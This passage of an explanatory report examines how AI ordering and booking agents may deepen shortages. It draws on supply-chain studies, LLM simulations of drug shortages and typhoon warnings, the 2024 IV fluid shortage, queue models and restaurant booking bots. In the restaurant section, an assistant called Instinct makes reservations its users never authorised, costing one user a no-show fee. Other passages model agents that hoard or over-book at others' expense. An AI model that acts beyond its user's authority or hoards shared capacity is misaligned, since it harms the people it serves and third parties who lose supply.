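Drivers behaved similarly after Superstorm Sandy hit the US east coast in 2012, queuing for petrol in lines hundreds of vehicles long. One man in a half-mile queue in New Jersey already had a tank three-quarters full, and told the *New York Times* he wanted the petrol because nobody knew how long the shortage would last. Other drivers used up the fuel they had while looking for more.

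Stockpiling can also spread up a supply chain. In the spring of 2020, American shoppers emptied the shelves of toilet paper, though Sterman wrote that they were using no more of it than before. *Consumers Aren't the Only Ones Who Need to Ration* (2020), a University of Texas at Austin column, described how retailers with empty shelves then over-ordered from wholesalers by even more than their customers had overbought.

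The right remedy depends on why people hoard. A limit on purchases removes the benefit of hoarding for people who do it for gain, but if people hoard out of fear, Sterman argues, a limit may convince them that the shortage is real and make the queues longer. Lee and colleagues, who attribute the bullwhip effect to rational behaviour, advise companies to change how the supply chain works rather than how its managers make decisions.

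Ordering software that correctly minimises hospital A's costs will inflate the hospital's orders when rationing makes that worthwhile, but not otherwise. A language model might inflate them even when doing so brings no benefit.

### Runs on a shared warehouse

The best field evidence is on stockpiling, not phantom orders. Bray and colleagues used daily records from 2011 to 2014 to study 73 large stores in one Chinese supermarket chain, all supplied by one Shanghai warehouse. The warehouse filled orders first come, first served, and nearly always in full or not at all. A store therefore gained nothing by inflating its orders but could gain by ordering early, as hospital A did in the first example.

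When the warehouse's stock of a product was in the lowest tenth of its usual range, the warehouse filled only 36% of orders for it, compared with 95% at other times. Stores also ordered most when stock was this low, and the chance that a store would order a given product on a given day rose from 9.6% to 12.8%. It rose in 60 of the 61 stores that had enough data. The pattern remained when Bray and colleagues allowed for prices, past sales and the following week's sales, so an expected rise in demand does not seem to explain it. The pattern was strongest for the products that the warehouse rationed most.

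Bray and colleagues compare this to a run on a bank. In a simplified version of their model, each of 73 stores keeps one unit of a product while the warehouse has plenty, but would keep three if the warehouse were about to run out. As long as the warehouse holds more than 146 units, each store replaces only what it sells. When stock falls to 146, every store orders two more units at once, which empties the warehouse. The goods are then spread over 73 stores, and a store that sells out can no longer restock from the warehouse.

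The real runs were milder. Bray and colleagues simulated how the stores would have ordered if they could not see the warehouse's stock, and estimated from this that the runs made the swings in orders and shipments 6% to 19% larger, depending on the measure.

The problem arose even though one company owned all 73 stores. The staff who placed the orders earned bonuses that depended partly on how often their own products ran out. Bray and colleagues interviewed two store managers, who readily said that their staff ordered in response to low warehouse stock. The managers saw securing supply as part of the job, not as antisocial, and would have considered it negligent not to watch the warehouse.

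The company's software does not seem to have caused the runs. It recommended an order for each product every morning, but its formula did not use the warehouse's stock level. The staff could see that figure on the same screen, and they changed about 10% of the recommended orders. A software agent that could also see the figure, and had a target based on one store's shortages, would have the information and the incentive to start a run.

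Jiang and colleagues had language models play the beer game, and total costs fell when every agent could see the stock at every tier and was told to use that information for the good of the whole chain. Those agents didn't compete with each other for the same goods, as the stores in Shanghai did. The Shanghai runs were possible because the stores could see the warehouse's stock levels, which Bray and colleagues suggest hiding from them.

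### Early warnings of drug shortages

A public warning alerts every buyer to a possible shortage at the same time. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates American drug shortages to test whether such warnings help. Language-model agents play competing manufacturers, a group of hospitals that buys the drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each quarter, the manufacturers decide whether to expand and the hospital group decides how much to order. The FDA agent can publish announcements but cannot require anyone to produce more.

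Cui and colleagues compared two policies on 40 past shortages for which the FDA had recorded no cause. The FDA agent either announced only confirmed shortages or also warned of possible ones. Early warnings raised the buyer's stockpiling from 7.7% to 16.9% on average, apparently measured against patients' normal needs. Total supply hardly changed, because the manufacturers were too unsure of future demand to invest.

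Alerts about confirmed shortages worked better. Cui and colleagues took 11 cases in which a manufacturer had stopped making a drug, and compared how long each shortage lasted in the simulation with how long it had lasted in reality. With GPT-4o as the model, the simulated shortages lasted 4.5% longer than the real ones when the FDA agent could issue alerts, and 19.1% longer when it could not. Without alerts, the buyer kept stockpiling after its deliveries fell short, and the manufacturers were more reluctant to expand because they had no signal they could trust.

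These figures depend a good deal on the set-up. A single agent represented all the hospitals, so the stockpiling cannot have come from competition between buyers like hospitals A and B. The agent's instructions were also to stockpile only after credible signals "such as FDA alerts", so an agent that followed them would stockpile more when it received more alerts.

The choice of model mattered more than the alerts. With alerts, the simulated shortages lasted 19.1% longer than the real ones under DeepSeek and 35.8% less time under Gemini. Cui and colleagues tested the simulation without alerts only on GPT-4o. The simulation gives a plausible reason why early warnings could backfire, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be.

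### A typhoon warning

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested whether agents overreact to a warning even when instructed to minimise the total cost of the whole supply chain. In their simulation, an overseas factory shipped goods through a port to an importer, which supplied a wholesaler, which supplied a retailer. Four copies of the same language model ran the four companies, and each could see only its own company's stock and orders.

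Customers wanted 0 to 8 units a day, with an average of 4. On day 11 all four agents learned that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. On day 15 an update either raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%, and both figures were accurate. Orders took four days to arrive, so the importer had to order on day 11 or 12 to build up stock in time.

The importer would lose about 12 units of supply in a three-day closure. Joo and colleagues' benchmark is an order-up-to policy that raises the importer's target by its expected loss, which is 6 units at a 50% chance of closure and 8.4 at 70%. The other companies do not raise their targets. The table gives the extra orders placed across the chain from day 11 to day 15 when the update raised the risk. The cost figures are averages over all outcomes, including those in which the port stayed open, and compare each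 chain's costs with its costs when it received no warning.

| | Extra orders | Change in cost | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark policy | 14.0 | −2.0 | −0.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 | +2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 | +7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 | +16.0% |

None of the four models made good use of the warning. Costs clearly rose for Opus and Sonnet, whose chains cost more on all ten demand sequences that Joo and colleagues tried. For Terra and Sol, the increase could easily have been chance. Even the best benchmark, which added only half as much stock, saved just 7.8, so responding to the warning could save the agents little but could raise their costs a good deal.

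False alarms accounted for most of the loss in the Terra and Sol chains but less than half in the Opus and Sonnet chains. Even when the port did close, no model's chain gained from the warning on average.

### How stocking up at every tier drains the importer

In this chain, extra stock helps most at the importer, because only the importer loses its deliveries when the port closes. The wholesaler and retailer can keep buying as long as the importer has something to sell. But in the Sol, Opus and Sonnet chains, the wholesaler and retailer stocked up too. One Sonnet retailer said it was ordering a little more than usual "to build a small buffer". The wholesaler supplied those extra units and replaced them from the importer, which left the importer with less stock just before its own deliveries stopped.

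Fixed rules had the same problem in Joo and colleagues' benchmark. When the update raised the risk and the port then closed, the chain's cost was 709 without a warning, 697 if only the importer added to its stock, and 787 if every company did. The importer's backlog grew from 108 to 147 unit-days (one unit-day is one unit owed for one day), and the retailer and the factory spent more on storage.

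However, the retailer's backlog fell from 66 to 38 unit-days, so its customers waited less. The score counts a unit the importer owes the wholesaler the same as a unit the retailer owes a customer, so a higher cost in this experiment does not always mean a worse shortage for the public.

This drain hurt Sonnet's chain most. In the same case, its wholesaler ordered more than usual before and during the closure, and the importer's backlog grew from 64 to 191 unit-days. This accounted for well over half of the chain's loss. The other three chains lost mainly by paying to store too much stock. The importer had only one customer in the simulation, but if it had also supplied a second wholesaler, that firm could have been left waiting instead.

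The amount of extra stock does not explain Sonnet's loss of 169. Opus ordered more and lost much less, and fixed rules that ordered as much extra as Sonnet lost only 23 to 37. Sonnet ordered late, placing just 27% of its extra orders on the two days when they could still reach the importer before the closure. By Joo and colleagues' estimates, Sonnet's agents also counted at most 27% of the goods already on the way, while the other models' agents counted between 47% and 90%. During the closure, Sonnet's importer ordered about two extra units a day, none of which could arrive until the port reopened.

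The instructions already included every company's costs, so a narrow objective cannot explain these losses. The agents misjudged how the chain would respond. They also lacked information, since a retailer that cannot see the importer's stock cannot know that its own small buffer will help deplete that stock.

In normal weather, the same models' orders varied less than customer demand at every tier, unlike those of the older and smaller models in the beer game and MANGO Arena. But Opus's chain still cost 44% more than the benchmark and Sonnet's 77% more, mainly because both chains held more stock.

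Joo and colleagues used one wording of the instructions and set all four models to a low level of reasoning, so other settings might produce smaller reactions. The large losses for Opus and Sonnet are well established for this set-up. Ten demand sequences are too few to say whether Terra does better than Sol.

### Stock that piles up by mistake

Some apparent cases of hoarding by AI agents are not hoarding. In MANGO Arena, Amar searched the agents' public messages for signs of hoarding, and the search flagged four messages from GLM and one from DeepSeek. She read all five and found them harmless. In one, a supplier was explaining why it had slowed production.

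*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) reported that collaborating AI agents did worse than a simple fixed rule because they hoarded inventory. In the simulation, a manufacturer ordered goods for both itself and a retailer. The manufacturer's warehouse filled up while the retailer's shelves emptied. The chain often met less than 5% of customer demand, compared with about 11% under the fixed rule.

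Dhar acknowledges that the program had no step for sending stock from the manufacturer to the retailer, so everything that arrived stayed in the warehouse without any agent deciding to keep it. Little of the decision-making came from a language model. In the main experiment, an ordinary Python function read the strategies from a prepared document, and fixed rules produced the ratings that Dhar attributes to a panel of AI experts. The fixed rule used for comparison was also a poor benchmark, since it left almost nine-tenths of demand unmet.

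The simulation is therefore evidence about a programming error and does not show that AI agents tend to hoard. Dhar's final version, which set new stock targets and had the manufacturer send goods on to the retailer, met all customer demand in each of three tests.

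## How lean stock turns one failure into a wider shortage

A firm can harm others by keeping too little stock, as well as by taking too much, like the hospitals and shops in the last section. When a factory stops, the firms it supplies can carry on only until their stock runs out, and then their own customers face a shortage.

### What just-in-time supply saves

Just-in-time supply means running with little stock and relying on deliveries that arrive when needed. A factory that used to buy a month's parts at once might instead buy a day's parts every day. It then needs less storage space and ties up less money in goods.

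In *Spread Too Thin*, Ortiz (2023) used news reports and company filings to identify when about 185 listed manufacturers adopted lean stock methods, and compared them with others in a sample of about 2,500 firms from 1971 to 2019. After adoption, a firm's stock fell by about 13% relative to its sales, its sales rose by 9% and its sales per worker rose by 7.5%. Adopters' sales growth was also about 17% less volatile. The methods may not have caused these gains, since better-run firms may be more likely to adopt them.

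An agent that minimises cost will tend to keep stock lean even if nobody tells it to. Every spare unit adds to the firm's holding cost each week, and the agent will keep it only if its data suggest the firm will need it. The Alibaba policy described earlier learns from the latest 90 days of data, in a simulation where the supplier never runs out. A policy trained this way sees no examples of a flood that closes a factory once in several years, so it does not learn to hold stock against one.

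### The gap between private and social stock

Even an agent with perfect data would hold too little if its objective left out other people's losses. Suppose a wholesaler stocks a drug for the pharmacies in its region. Weekly demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. A spare unit costs the wholesaler h = 1. A missing unit costs it b = 4 in lost profit, and costs the pharmacies and their patients another 15.

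Under the rule given earlier, the wholesaler should hold enough stock to meet all demand with probability b/(b + h), which here is 4/5, or 80%. If demand follows a bell curve, that means holding 0.84 standard deviations more than average demand, or about 117 units (100 + 0.84 × 20). If we count everyone's losses, a missing unit costs 19, so the probability rises to 19/20, or 95%, and the target rises to about 133 units (100 + 1.645 × 20).

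| | Best for the wholesaler | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Stock target | 117 | 133 |
| Average units short per week | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Wholesaler's weekly cost | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Pharmacies' and patients' weekly cost | 33.5 | 6.3 |
| Total weekly cost | 61.5 | 41.3 |

Holding 16 more units, 133 instead of 117, would cost the wholesaler 7 a week and save the others 27. The 27 that the others lose without those units is a scarcity externality. An agent that found the wholesaler holding 133 units would cut the stock to 117 and correctly report that this saved the wholesaler 7 a week.

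The gap depends on how much of the loss falls on others. If the pharmacies could easily buy the drug elsewhere, a missing unit would do them little harm, and 117 might be about right.

### When firms run out together

Pharmacies can buy elsewhere only if other wholesalers still have stock. A wholesaler with a stock target of 117 runs short in 20% of weeks. Two such wholesalers are both short in 4% of weeks if their shortages are unrelated, but this can rise to up to 20% if the shortages have the same cause, such as a fault at a factory that supplies them both.

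Wholesalers that use similar forecasting software could all run short at the same time. Suppose ten wholesalers each forecast demand with a typical error of 10 units. If their errors are unrelated, they largely cancel out, and the combined forecast is typically wrong by about 32 units (10 times the square root of 10). If all ten use the same model and make the same 10-unit error, the combined forecast is wrong by 100 units. When the model forecasts too little demand, all ten hold too little stock, and none has any to spare for the others.

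This argument is theoretical, but there is some reason to expect different models to make the same errors. Jiang and colleagues tested language models from two companies in the beer game, and all of them undercounted goods on the way.

### How failures spread through a supply network

One firm's failure can also stop firms that never deal with it directly. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) cites this case and models mathematically how such failures spread.

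In the model, each firm needs m different parts and has n possible suppliers for each. Any one link between a firm and a supplier works with probability x. To produce, a firm needs at least one working link, for every part, to a supplier that can itself produce. If each supplier can produce with probability r, then

> chance that the firm can produce = (1 − (1 − x × r)ⁿ)ᵐ

Here x × r is the chance that a given supplier delivers, and (1 − x × r)ⁿ is the chance that all n suppliers of a part fail to deliver. Suppose each firm needs two parts and has two suppliers for each. Firms in the first tier of the chain can always produce. Applying the formula once for each later tier gives the share of firms in that tier that can produce.

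| Chance that a link works | After 2 tiers | After 5 tiers | After 10 tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| 84% | 92% | 87% | 83% |
| 75% | 78% | 47% | under 1% |

An extremely long chain has a sharp threshold, at about 84.4% in this example, which Elliott and colleagues call a precipice. About 79% of firms can produce just above the threshold, but almost none can just below it.

Firms can pay to make their links more reliable. A planner who counted everyone's output would never stop at the precipice, because a little more spending there brings a very large gain. But Elliott and colleagues prove that firms considering only their own profit can end up there over a whole range of costs. A firm does not profit from the production it makes possible further down the chain, and it can spend less on its own links when its suppliers are very reliable.

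Real supply chains have a limited number of tiers, and the table shows that a one-point fall in reliability does little damage even after ten. The model is therefore better evidence that a moderate shock can do great damage to a real supply chain than that a tiny shock can.

The model does not include stock, but its results suggest why stock matters. A firm that can work from its own stock can do without its suppliers for a while, so the chain of dependence stops there. Lean stock in effect makes the chain longer. In the model, when links work 75% of the time, going from two tiers to five cuts the share of working firms from 78% to 47%.

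Ortiz looked for this kind of vulnerability in company data. When severe weather struck the area around a supplier's headquarters, its just-in-time customers' sales did about 8.6% worse than those of its other customers. This result comes from only 172 firms, and a looser comparison found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The study also measures harm to the lean firms themselves, and that harm gives them some reason to hold more stock.

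Ortiz simulated the effect on the whole economy. A supply shock about as severe as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic cut output more than twice as much in an economy with modern stock levels as in one modelled on the 1970s and 1980s. In normal times, firms in the leaner economy earned 8.8% more profit.

### The American IV fluid shortage of 2024

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a North Carolina factory owned by the medical supplier Baxter International. The factory had been making 1.5 million bags of intravenous (IV) fluid a day, 60% of the American supply, according to KFF Health News' *Your Next Hospital Stay Could Involve Fewer IV Fluid Bags. Here's Why*. Hospitals use these fluids to hydrate patients and give them drugs.

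Baxter began rationing immediately. It told Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, to expect 40% of its usual supply, as Becker's reported in *US hospitals face IV fluid shortage* (2024). The second-largest supplier, B. Braun, then temporarily closed two plants in Florida as another hurricane approached, according to APSF's *The sterile intravenous IV fluid shortage crisis update*.

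A hospital that bought only from Baxter and received 40% of its usual supply would have fallen short each day by 60% of its normal use. Ten days of stock would have covered that gap for about 17 days, and 30 days of stock would have covered it for 50. After the hurricane, the purchasing group Premier surveyed health care organisations. O'Reilly reports in *Fixing IV fluid shortage only a start in addressing drug supply* that 53.9% of those with shortages had at most ten days' supply left. Nearly 20% had postponed procedures.

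For *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage*, Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues (2026) asked 200 specialists about their hospitals' experience. Only 17 replied, so the results are a rough guide. Before the hurricane, all 17 hospitals had at least three days' supply, but only two had more than 30. None ran out during the shortage, but 11 had to limit which patients could receive fluids and five cancelled elective surgery. About half had a backup supplier, but no hospital got enough from one to end its shortage.

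One doctor blamed "just in time purchasing" and complained that hospital managers would not "plan more than 30 seconds in advance". Others pointed out that goods that expire are hard to stockpile.

Hospitals coped mainly by using less. The University of Utah Hospital cut its use from 5.5 bags per admission to 3.5, as Johnson, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe in *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage*. Kidney injuries became slightly more common, but deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change significantly. In the survey by Gorgens and colleagues, hospitals cut their use by 40% on average. If a hospital was receiving 40% of its usual deliveries, a cut of that size would have made ten days of stock last 50 days instead of 17.

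The main cause of this shortage was that one factory made 60% of the country's supply, not that hospitals held thin stock. A month of the factory's output is 45 million bags, or 18 days' normal use for the whole country, so most hospitals would have needed far more stock to make up for the loss. But their stock affected how soon they had to ration fluids and how much they could spare for each other. Three of the 17 hospitals gave fluids to a neighbour, and two had to ask for some.

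The risk was not new. Hurricane Maria damaged three Baxter fluid factories in Puerto Rico in 2017, and the 2024 shortage was the tenth severe shortage of IV fluids since the University of Utah began keeping track in 2001. Even so, only seven of the 17 hospitals had an emergency plan that specifically covered IV fluids.

### Have firms rebuilt their stocks?

Many firms have added stock since the pandemic, but not all. Europe's 1,000 largest listed companies held goods for an average of 68.9 days before selling them, the longest in a decade, according to a 2025 Hackett Group survey published by the Omaha World-Herald. Slow sales would also raise this figure, so some of the increase may not be deliberate.

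The Iran war gave firms another reason to stock up in 2026. *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026) reports an August survey in which 81% of supply chain professionals said their firms were building extra stock or were about to. The Swiss packaging maker SIG added about €80 million of inventory in half a year, some of it on purpose, but said it might run this down by the end of the year.

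Carmakers have been slower to change. A chip shortage cut North American production by 2.3 million vehicles in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021). The U.S. Department of Commerce found that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. Yet in July 2026 carmakers were still buying chips largely for immediate needs, according to Liu's *Auto chip demand recovers, but restocking remains elusive* (2026). By November the chipmaker Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed", partly because its competitors had moved capacity to AI data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). A carmaker that starts rebuilding its stock now will be competing for scarce chips.

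### The case for lean operation

Stock can hide problems as well as protect against them. Suppose a machine that makes 100 parts a day develops a fault. If the next stage works through 20 days of older parts first, the machine will make 2,000 bad parts before anyone tries to fit one. With one day of stock, it will make about 100. Lean stock also means fewer goods expire or become obsolete.

Small, frequent orders also avoid the swings in suppliers' orders that batching causes, which benefits suppliers as well as the firm. This fits with Ortiz's finding that just-in-time firms had steadier sales.

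Supporters of the method also say that critics misunderstand it. One supporter, who wrote an early book on lean manufacturing, argues in an article for ASQ, a professional society for quality management, that the essence of the method is to produce what customers are asking for, and that many supposedly lean firms lack the flexibility to do this. On this view, a firm that cuts its stock without becoming more flexible has copied only the easy part. Byrne (2026), in *'Just in Case' Inventory Is Just More Problems*, adds that manufacturers with large buffers still end up with too little stock.

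These are good arguments against stockpiling every part at every stage, but they are much weaker for a product like IV fluid, where one factory can stop for weeks and flexibility at the hospital cannot replace the lost supply. According to Retail Dive, even Toyota, the carmaker most associated with just-in-time supply, redesigned its supply chain after the 2011 earthquake in Japan.

### When to build stock and when to release it

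Firms can hold more stock without taking much supply from others if they build it while supply is ample. That stock then reduces what they need from their suppliers in a shortage, when stockpiling would leave less for others.

Hospitals A and B each need 50 units a week, and their supplier can normally deliver 120. If each orders 60 a week for three weeks, each builds a reserve of 30. If a fault then cuts supply to 80 a week, each hospital can order 40 and take 10 from its reserve, so the reserves cover the shortfall for three weeks.

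Now suppose neither hospital has a reserve, and hospital A tries to buy 30 extra units in the first week of the cut. If its order for 80 units arrives first, it gets everything and hospital B gets nothing, at a cost of 2,500.

Rebuilding the reserves too quickly can cause a second shortage. If each hospital tries to replace all 30 units in the first week after supply recovers, together they will order 160 units from a supplier that can deliver 120. They can avoid this by spreading the purchases over three weeks again.

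China's oil purchases in 2026 followed the first two steps. According to Occhino, China built record reserves before the Iran war disrupted shipments, then cut its imports from more than 11.5 million barrels a day to under 7 million. This helped push the oil price below $70 in early July, though analysts warned that it could climb back towards $90 once China resumed heavy buying.

Manufacturers seem to have stockpiled at a worse time in late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GEP Says October Stockpiling Could Slow Factory Purchasing in 2027* (2026), a measure of precautionary stockpiling in North America more than doubled between September and October, while reports of material shortages were above their long-run average for the eighth month in a row. But those reports were at their lowest since March, so firms may have been taking advantage of an easier market.

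An ordinary ordering agent is likely to get the timing wrong in both directions. In good times, it treats the reserve as a cost. Keeping 30 units costs a hospital 30 a week and saves it 1,500 in a three-week supply cut, so the reserve pays for itself only if such cuts come at least once every 50 weeks. The hurricanes that hit Baxter's factories came seven years apart. For the reserve to pay for itself at that interval, a missing unit would have to cost about 364 instead of 50. That figure might be fair if it included harm to patients, but a hospital's own accounts may leave that harm out.

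In a shortage, deliveries take longer and the agent raises its target, so it orders more when it should order less. But ordering less is risky for the hospital. If hospital A orders only 40 units and the supply cut outlasts its reserve, it will have passed up units that hospital B may now be storing.

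## How scheduling and booking agents crowd shared capacity

A hospital can keep a spare unit of a drug for next week, but a slot at a delivery dock, a clinic appointment or an hour of computing is lost if nobody uses it at its scheduled time. Users therefore cannot build a reserve in quiet weeks, as the two hospitals did, and draw on it in busy ones. When a scheduling agent books a slot for one user, others have to take a later one or go without.

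### The delay one job adds to others

Suppose several firms' agents send jobs to a shared computer that runs one job at a time. It finishes 10 jobs an hour on average, and 9 arrive. Jobs arrive at random and some take longer than others, so a queue forms even though the computer can keep up. Write μ for the service rate (10) and λ for the arrival rate (9). In the standard model of such a queue,

> average time a job spends in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)
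>
> delay an extra job adds to others = λ / (μ − λ)²

A job therefore spends one hour in the system, waiting included, and adds nine hours of delay to other jobs.

The second formula follows from the first. The jobs that arrive in an hour spend a total of λ/(μ − λ) hours in the system. If λ rises slightly, this total grows by μ/(μ − λ)² for each extra job, which is 10 hours here. The extra job spends one of those hours in the system, and the other nine are added delay for other jobs.

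A job that needs six minutes of computing delays other jobs by a total of nine hours because the computer is idle only 10% of the time. The job behind it starts late, then the one behind that, until a gap in arrivals absorbs the delay. The total is equivalent to delaying 90 jobs by six minutes each.

| Arrivals per hour | Extra job's own time | Delay added to others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
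| 8 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 38 hours |

The harm depends on how tight supply is, as it does with the hospitals' orders. An agent that minimises its own firm's waiting time takes into account only the middle column.

### Why self-interested users join too often

Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, modeled a queue in which each arriving user sees how many jobs are in the system and either joins or leaves. Every completed job has the same value, and every hour in the system has the same cost. Naor proved that users who act in their own interest make this queue too long.

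Suppose a job is worth $10 to its user, each hour it spends in the system costs the user $10, and jobs now arrive as fast as the computer can run them, at 10 an hour. A user who finds nine jobs in the system expects to spend an hour there and just breaks even, so users keep joining until the system holds 10 jobs. Users as a group would do best with a limit of 4 jobs, according to Naor's formula.

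| Most jobs allowed in | Jobs finished per hour | Average number in the system | Value of jobs | Cost of time | Net gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (users decide) | 9.1 | 5 | $91 | $50 | $41 |
| 4 (best for all) | 8 | 2 | $80 | $20 | $60 |

The computer finishes fewer jobs under the lower limit, but its users gain almost 50% more. Under the higher limit, the users who took the last places gained almost nothing from joining and made those behind them wait longer. An operator could enforce the lower limit with a cap or a toll, which in this example would have to be between $5 and $6.

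The user's own break-even point does not depend on the arrival rate. An agent following it will join a queue of nine as readily at busy times as at quiet ones, even though more users will soon arrive behind it at busy times.

Yechiali (1971) found the same conflict between private and common interest with more general patterns of arrival. The conflict also affects how long users stay. In *Regulation of a single-server queue with customers having nonincreasing stochastic marginal utilities*, Jacobovic (2020) modelled customers who decide for themselves when to leave the server and found that they overuse it. An agent that keeps a rented processor running for a slightly better answer would overuse the processor in the same way.

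These models assume that every user is equally deserving, which is more reasonable for batch computing jobs than for patients. A clinic that capped its queue at the efficient length could turn away a patient who needed urgent care but arrived at a busy time.

### Holding several slots and cancelling late

A booking system replaces the visible queue with a calendar, which lets users take more than they need. In speculative booking, an agent reserves several slots for one client, waits to see which suits best, and cancels the others. If cancelling is free, this benefits the client even when the extra slots will probably go unused. For example, a second slot with a 10% chance of being worth $20 more to the client than the first is worth $2 on average to hold.

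A clinic might have 20 appointments on Friday and 20 patients who each need one. Five patients use agents that book three slots each. Those agents take 15 slots, and five of the other 15 patients take the rest, so the calendar is full by Thursday morning. On Thursday evening, the agents cancel the ten slots they do not need. If the clinic can refill only half of these at short notice, it sees 15 patients, turns away five and has five empty slots.

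The spare bookings resemble phantom orders, the inflated orders that buyers place when goods are scarce. But a supplier can still sell the goods after a buyer cancels, while an appointment slot released too late goes unused. The clinic could protect itself by overbooking, but patients may then have to wait if everyone turns up.

Agents can also reduce waste. An agent that watches for cancellations all night may fill a slot that would otherwise have stayed empty. Whether agents leave more slots unused overall therefore depends on how many bookings they cancel, how late they cancel them, and how many otherwise empty slots they fill.

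### AI agents and restaurant tables

Most recent reports of AI agents crowding a booking system come from restaurants. These agents usually work for diners, not firms, but they compete for an equally fixed supply. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, reports that the booking platform Resy banned an entrepreneur in August. His agent had been searching for a table at one Manhattan steakhouse "hundreds of times every hour of the day". Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Resy has since banned bots outright.

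It is harder to show that agents cause other diners to miss out. Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, describes trying to book a San Francisco restaurant as soon as it released its tables. A month of reservations was gone in about 90 seconds. Barmann reasonably suspected bots, but a popular restaurant can also sell out quickly to people.

Barmann also relays the best evidence on cancellations. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the New York restaurant Golden Steer, told the magazine Grub Street that AI bookings "have the highest likelihood of cancellation" and contain the most errors, such as a table for five booked for a party of two, which leaves three seats empty that nobody meant to hold. Another assistant, Instinct, made reservations its users had not authorised and cost one of them a $200 no-show fee, according to Direct Message News'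 *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026).

So some of the waste comes from mistakes, which better software could reduce. None of these reports documents an agent that deliberately held several tables and cancelled the spares. Signorelli's comparison is one owner's experience and includes no figures.

Many AI bookings cause no such trouble. In September, restaurants seated 190,000 diners who had booked through ChatGPT's authorised link to the booking platform OpenTable, according to EconoTimes' *OpenTable’s ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026). In Britain, where Meta launched its personal agent Muse on 24 November, restaurants have reported problems with automated phone and online requests. But nobody has published comprehensive figures on the scale of the disruption there, according to Business Quarter's *AI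 agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

Some restaurant owners are responding by encouraging people to book by phone. Faisal reports that Jeremy King, who owns several London restaurants, told diners they would find it much easier to get a prime table that way. This may keep some agents out, though Muse and its rivals can phone too. Ordinary customers also lose the convenience of booking online.

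### Sharing a fixed resource by bidding

An operator can also let users bid for shares of its capacity. Under the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed in 1997 for communication networks, each user chooses how much to pay, and the operator divides the capacity in proportion to the payments. A user who pays $30 when the others pay $10 in total gets three-quarters of the capacity.

If every user treats the price per unit as fixed, the capacity goes to those who value it most. But a large user can see that its own bid raises the price, so it bids less, which reduces the total value users get from the capacity. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) recounts Johari and Tsitsiklis's proof that this total is still at least 75% of the maximum when no user can gain by changing only its own bid. The proof assumes that each extra unit of capacity is worth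 no more to a user than the one before.

In the worst case, one large firm gets $2 of value from each unit of computing and a great many tiny firms get $1. If there are 100 units, giving them all to the large firm would produce the most value, $200. But the tiny firms will bid the price up to $1. With a share s of the capacity, the large firm gains from bidding more only while 2 × (1 − s) exceeds $1, so it stops at half. The total value is then 50 × $2 + 50 × $1 = $150, or 75% of the maximum.

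In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how language models bid under this mechanism. They ran copies of Google's Gemini Pro in separate sessions so no agent could read another's reasoning. In the main example, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. If both pursue only their own gain, each bids 0.5, receives half the resource (worth 1) and makes a profit of 0.5.

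How the agents bid depended largely on their instructions. Agents told to maximise only their current round's profit settled on the selfish bids. Agents told only to maximise their total over many rounds changed their bids very slowly, and their final bids depended on their first moves. A third prompt explained that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, each would keep the same share for less money. It also advised the agents to signal with a low bid, match a low bidder and punish a high one. Over repeated 10-round games, these agents cut their bids and approached the highest joint profit.

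Yao and colleagues conclude that the models tend to cooperate when they play many rounds and know that one agent's gain need not be another's loss. That conclusion seems too strong for the bidding game, because the prompt included the cooperative strategy.

The cooperation also did not relieve crowding. Yao and colleagues count the agents' payments as a pure loss, so their "social optimum" is the outcome where the agents pay the least. If both agents bid 0.1 instead of 0.5, each still gets half the resource, and each agent's profit rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The operator loses that revenue, so it has less reason to add capacity.

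The second experiment by Yao and colleagues is closer to a crowded facility, although they present it as a game about quantities and prices. Each agent chooses how many units to use, and the cost per unit equals the total number of units all agents use. One agent's extra use raises the others' costs, much as an extra job lengthens a queue. If each unit is worth 15, two agents that each maximize only their own profit would use 5 units each and make a profit of 25 each. If each used 3.75 units instead, each would make about 28.

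The two agents started at a resource use of 5 and cut it to 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one agent's opponent take more, the agent retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent backed down. But near the end of a 10-round game, with little future cooperation to protect, an agent raised its use to 4.5 and then to 5.25. Agents also stopped cooperating when one valued the resource much more than the other.

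Groups of more than two agents kept cooperating only if each agent could see what every other agent did. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, although the total was all they needed to calculate their profits. Booking calendars usually show which slots are free but not who took the others, so agents using them may lack the information this cooperation depended on.

### Shifts that follow demand

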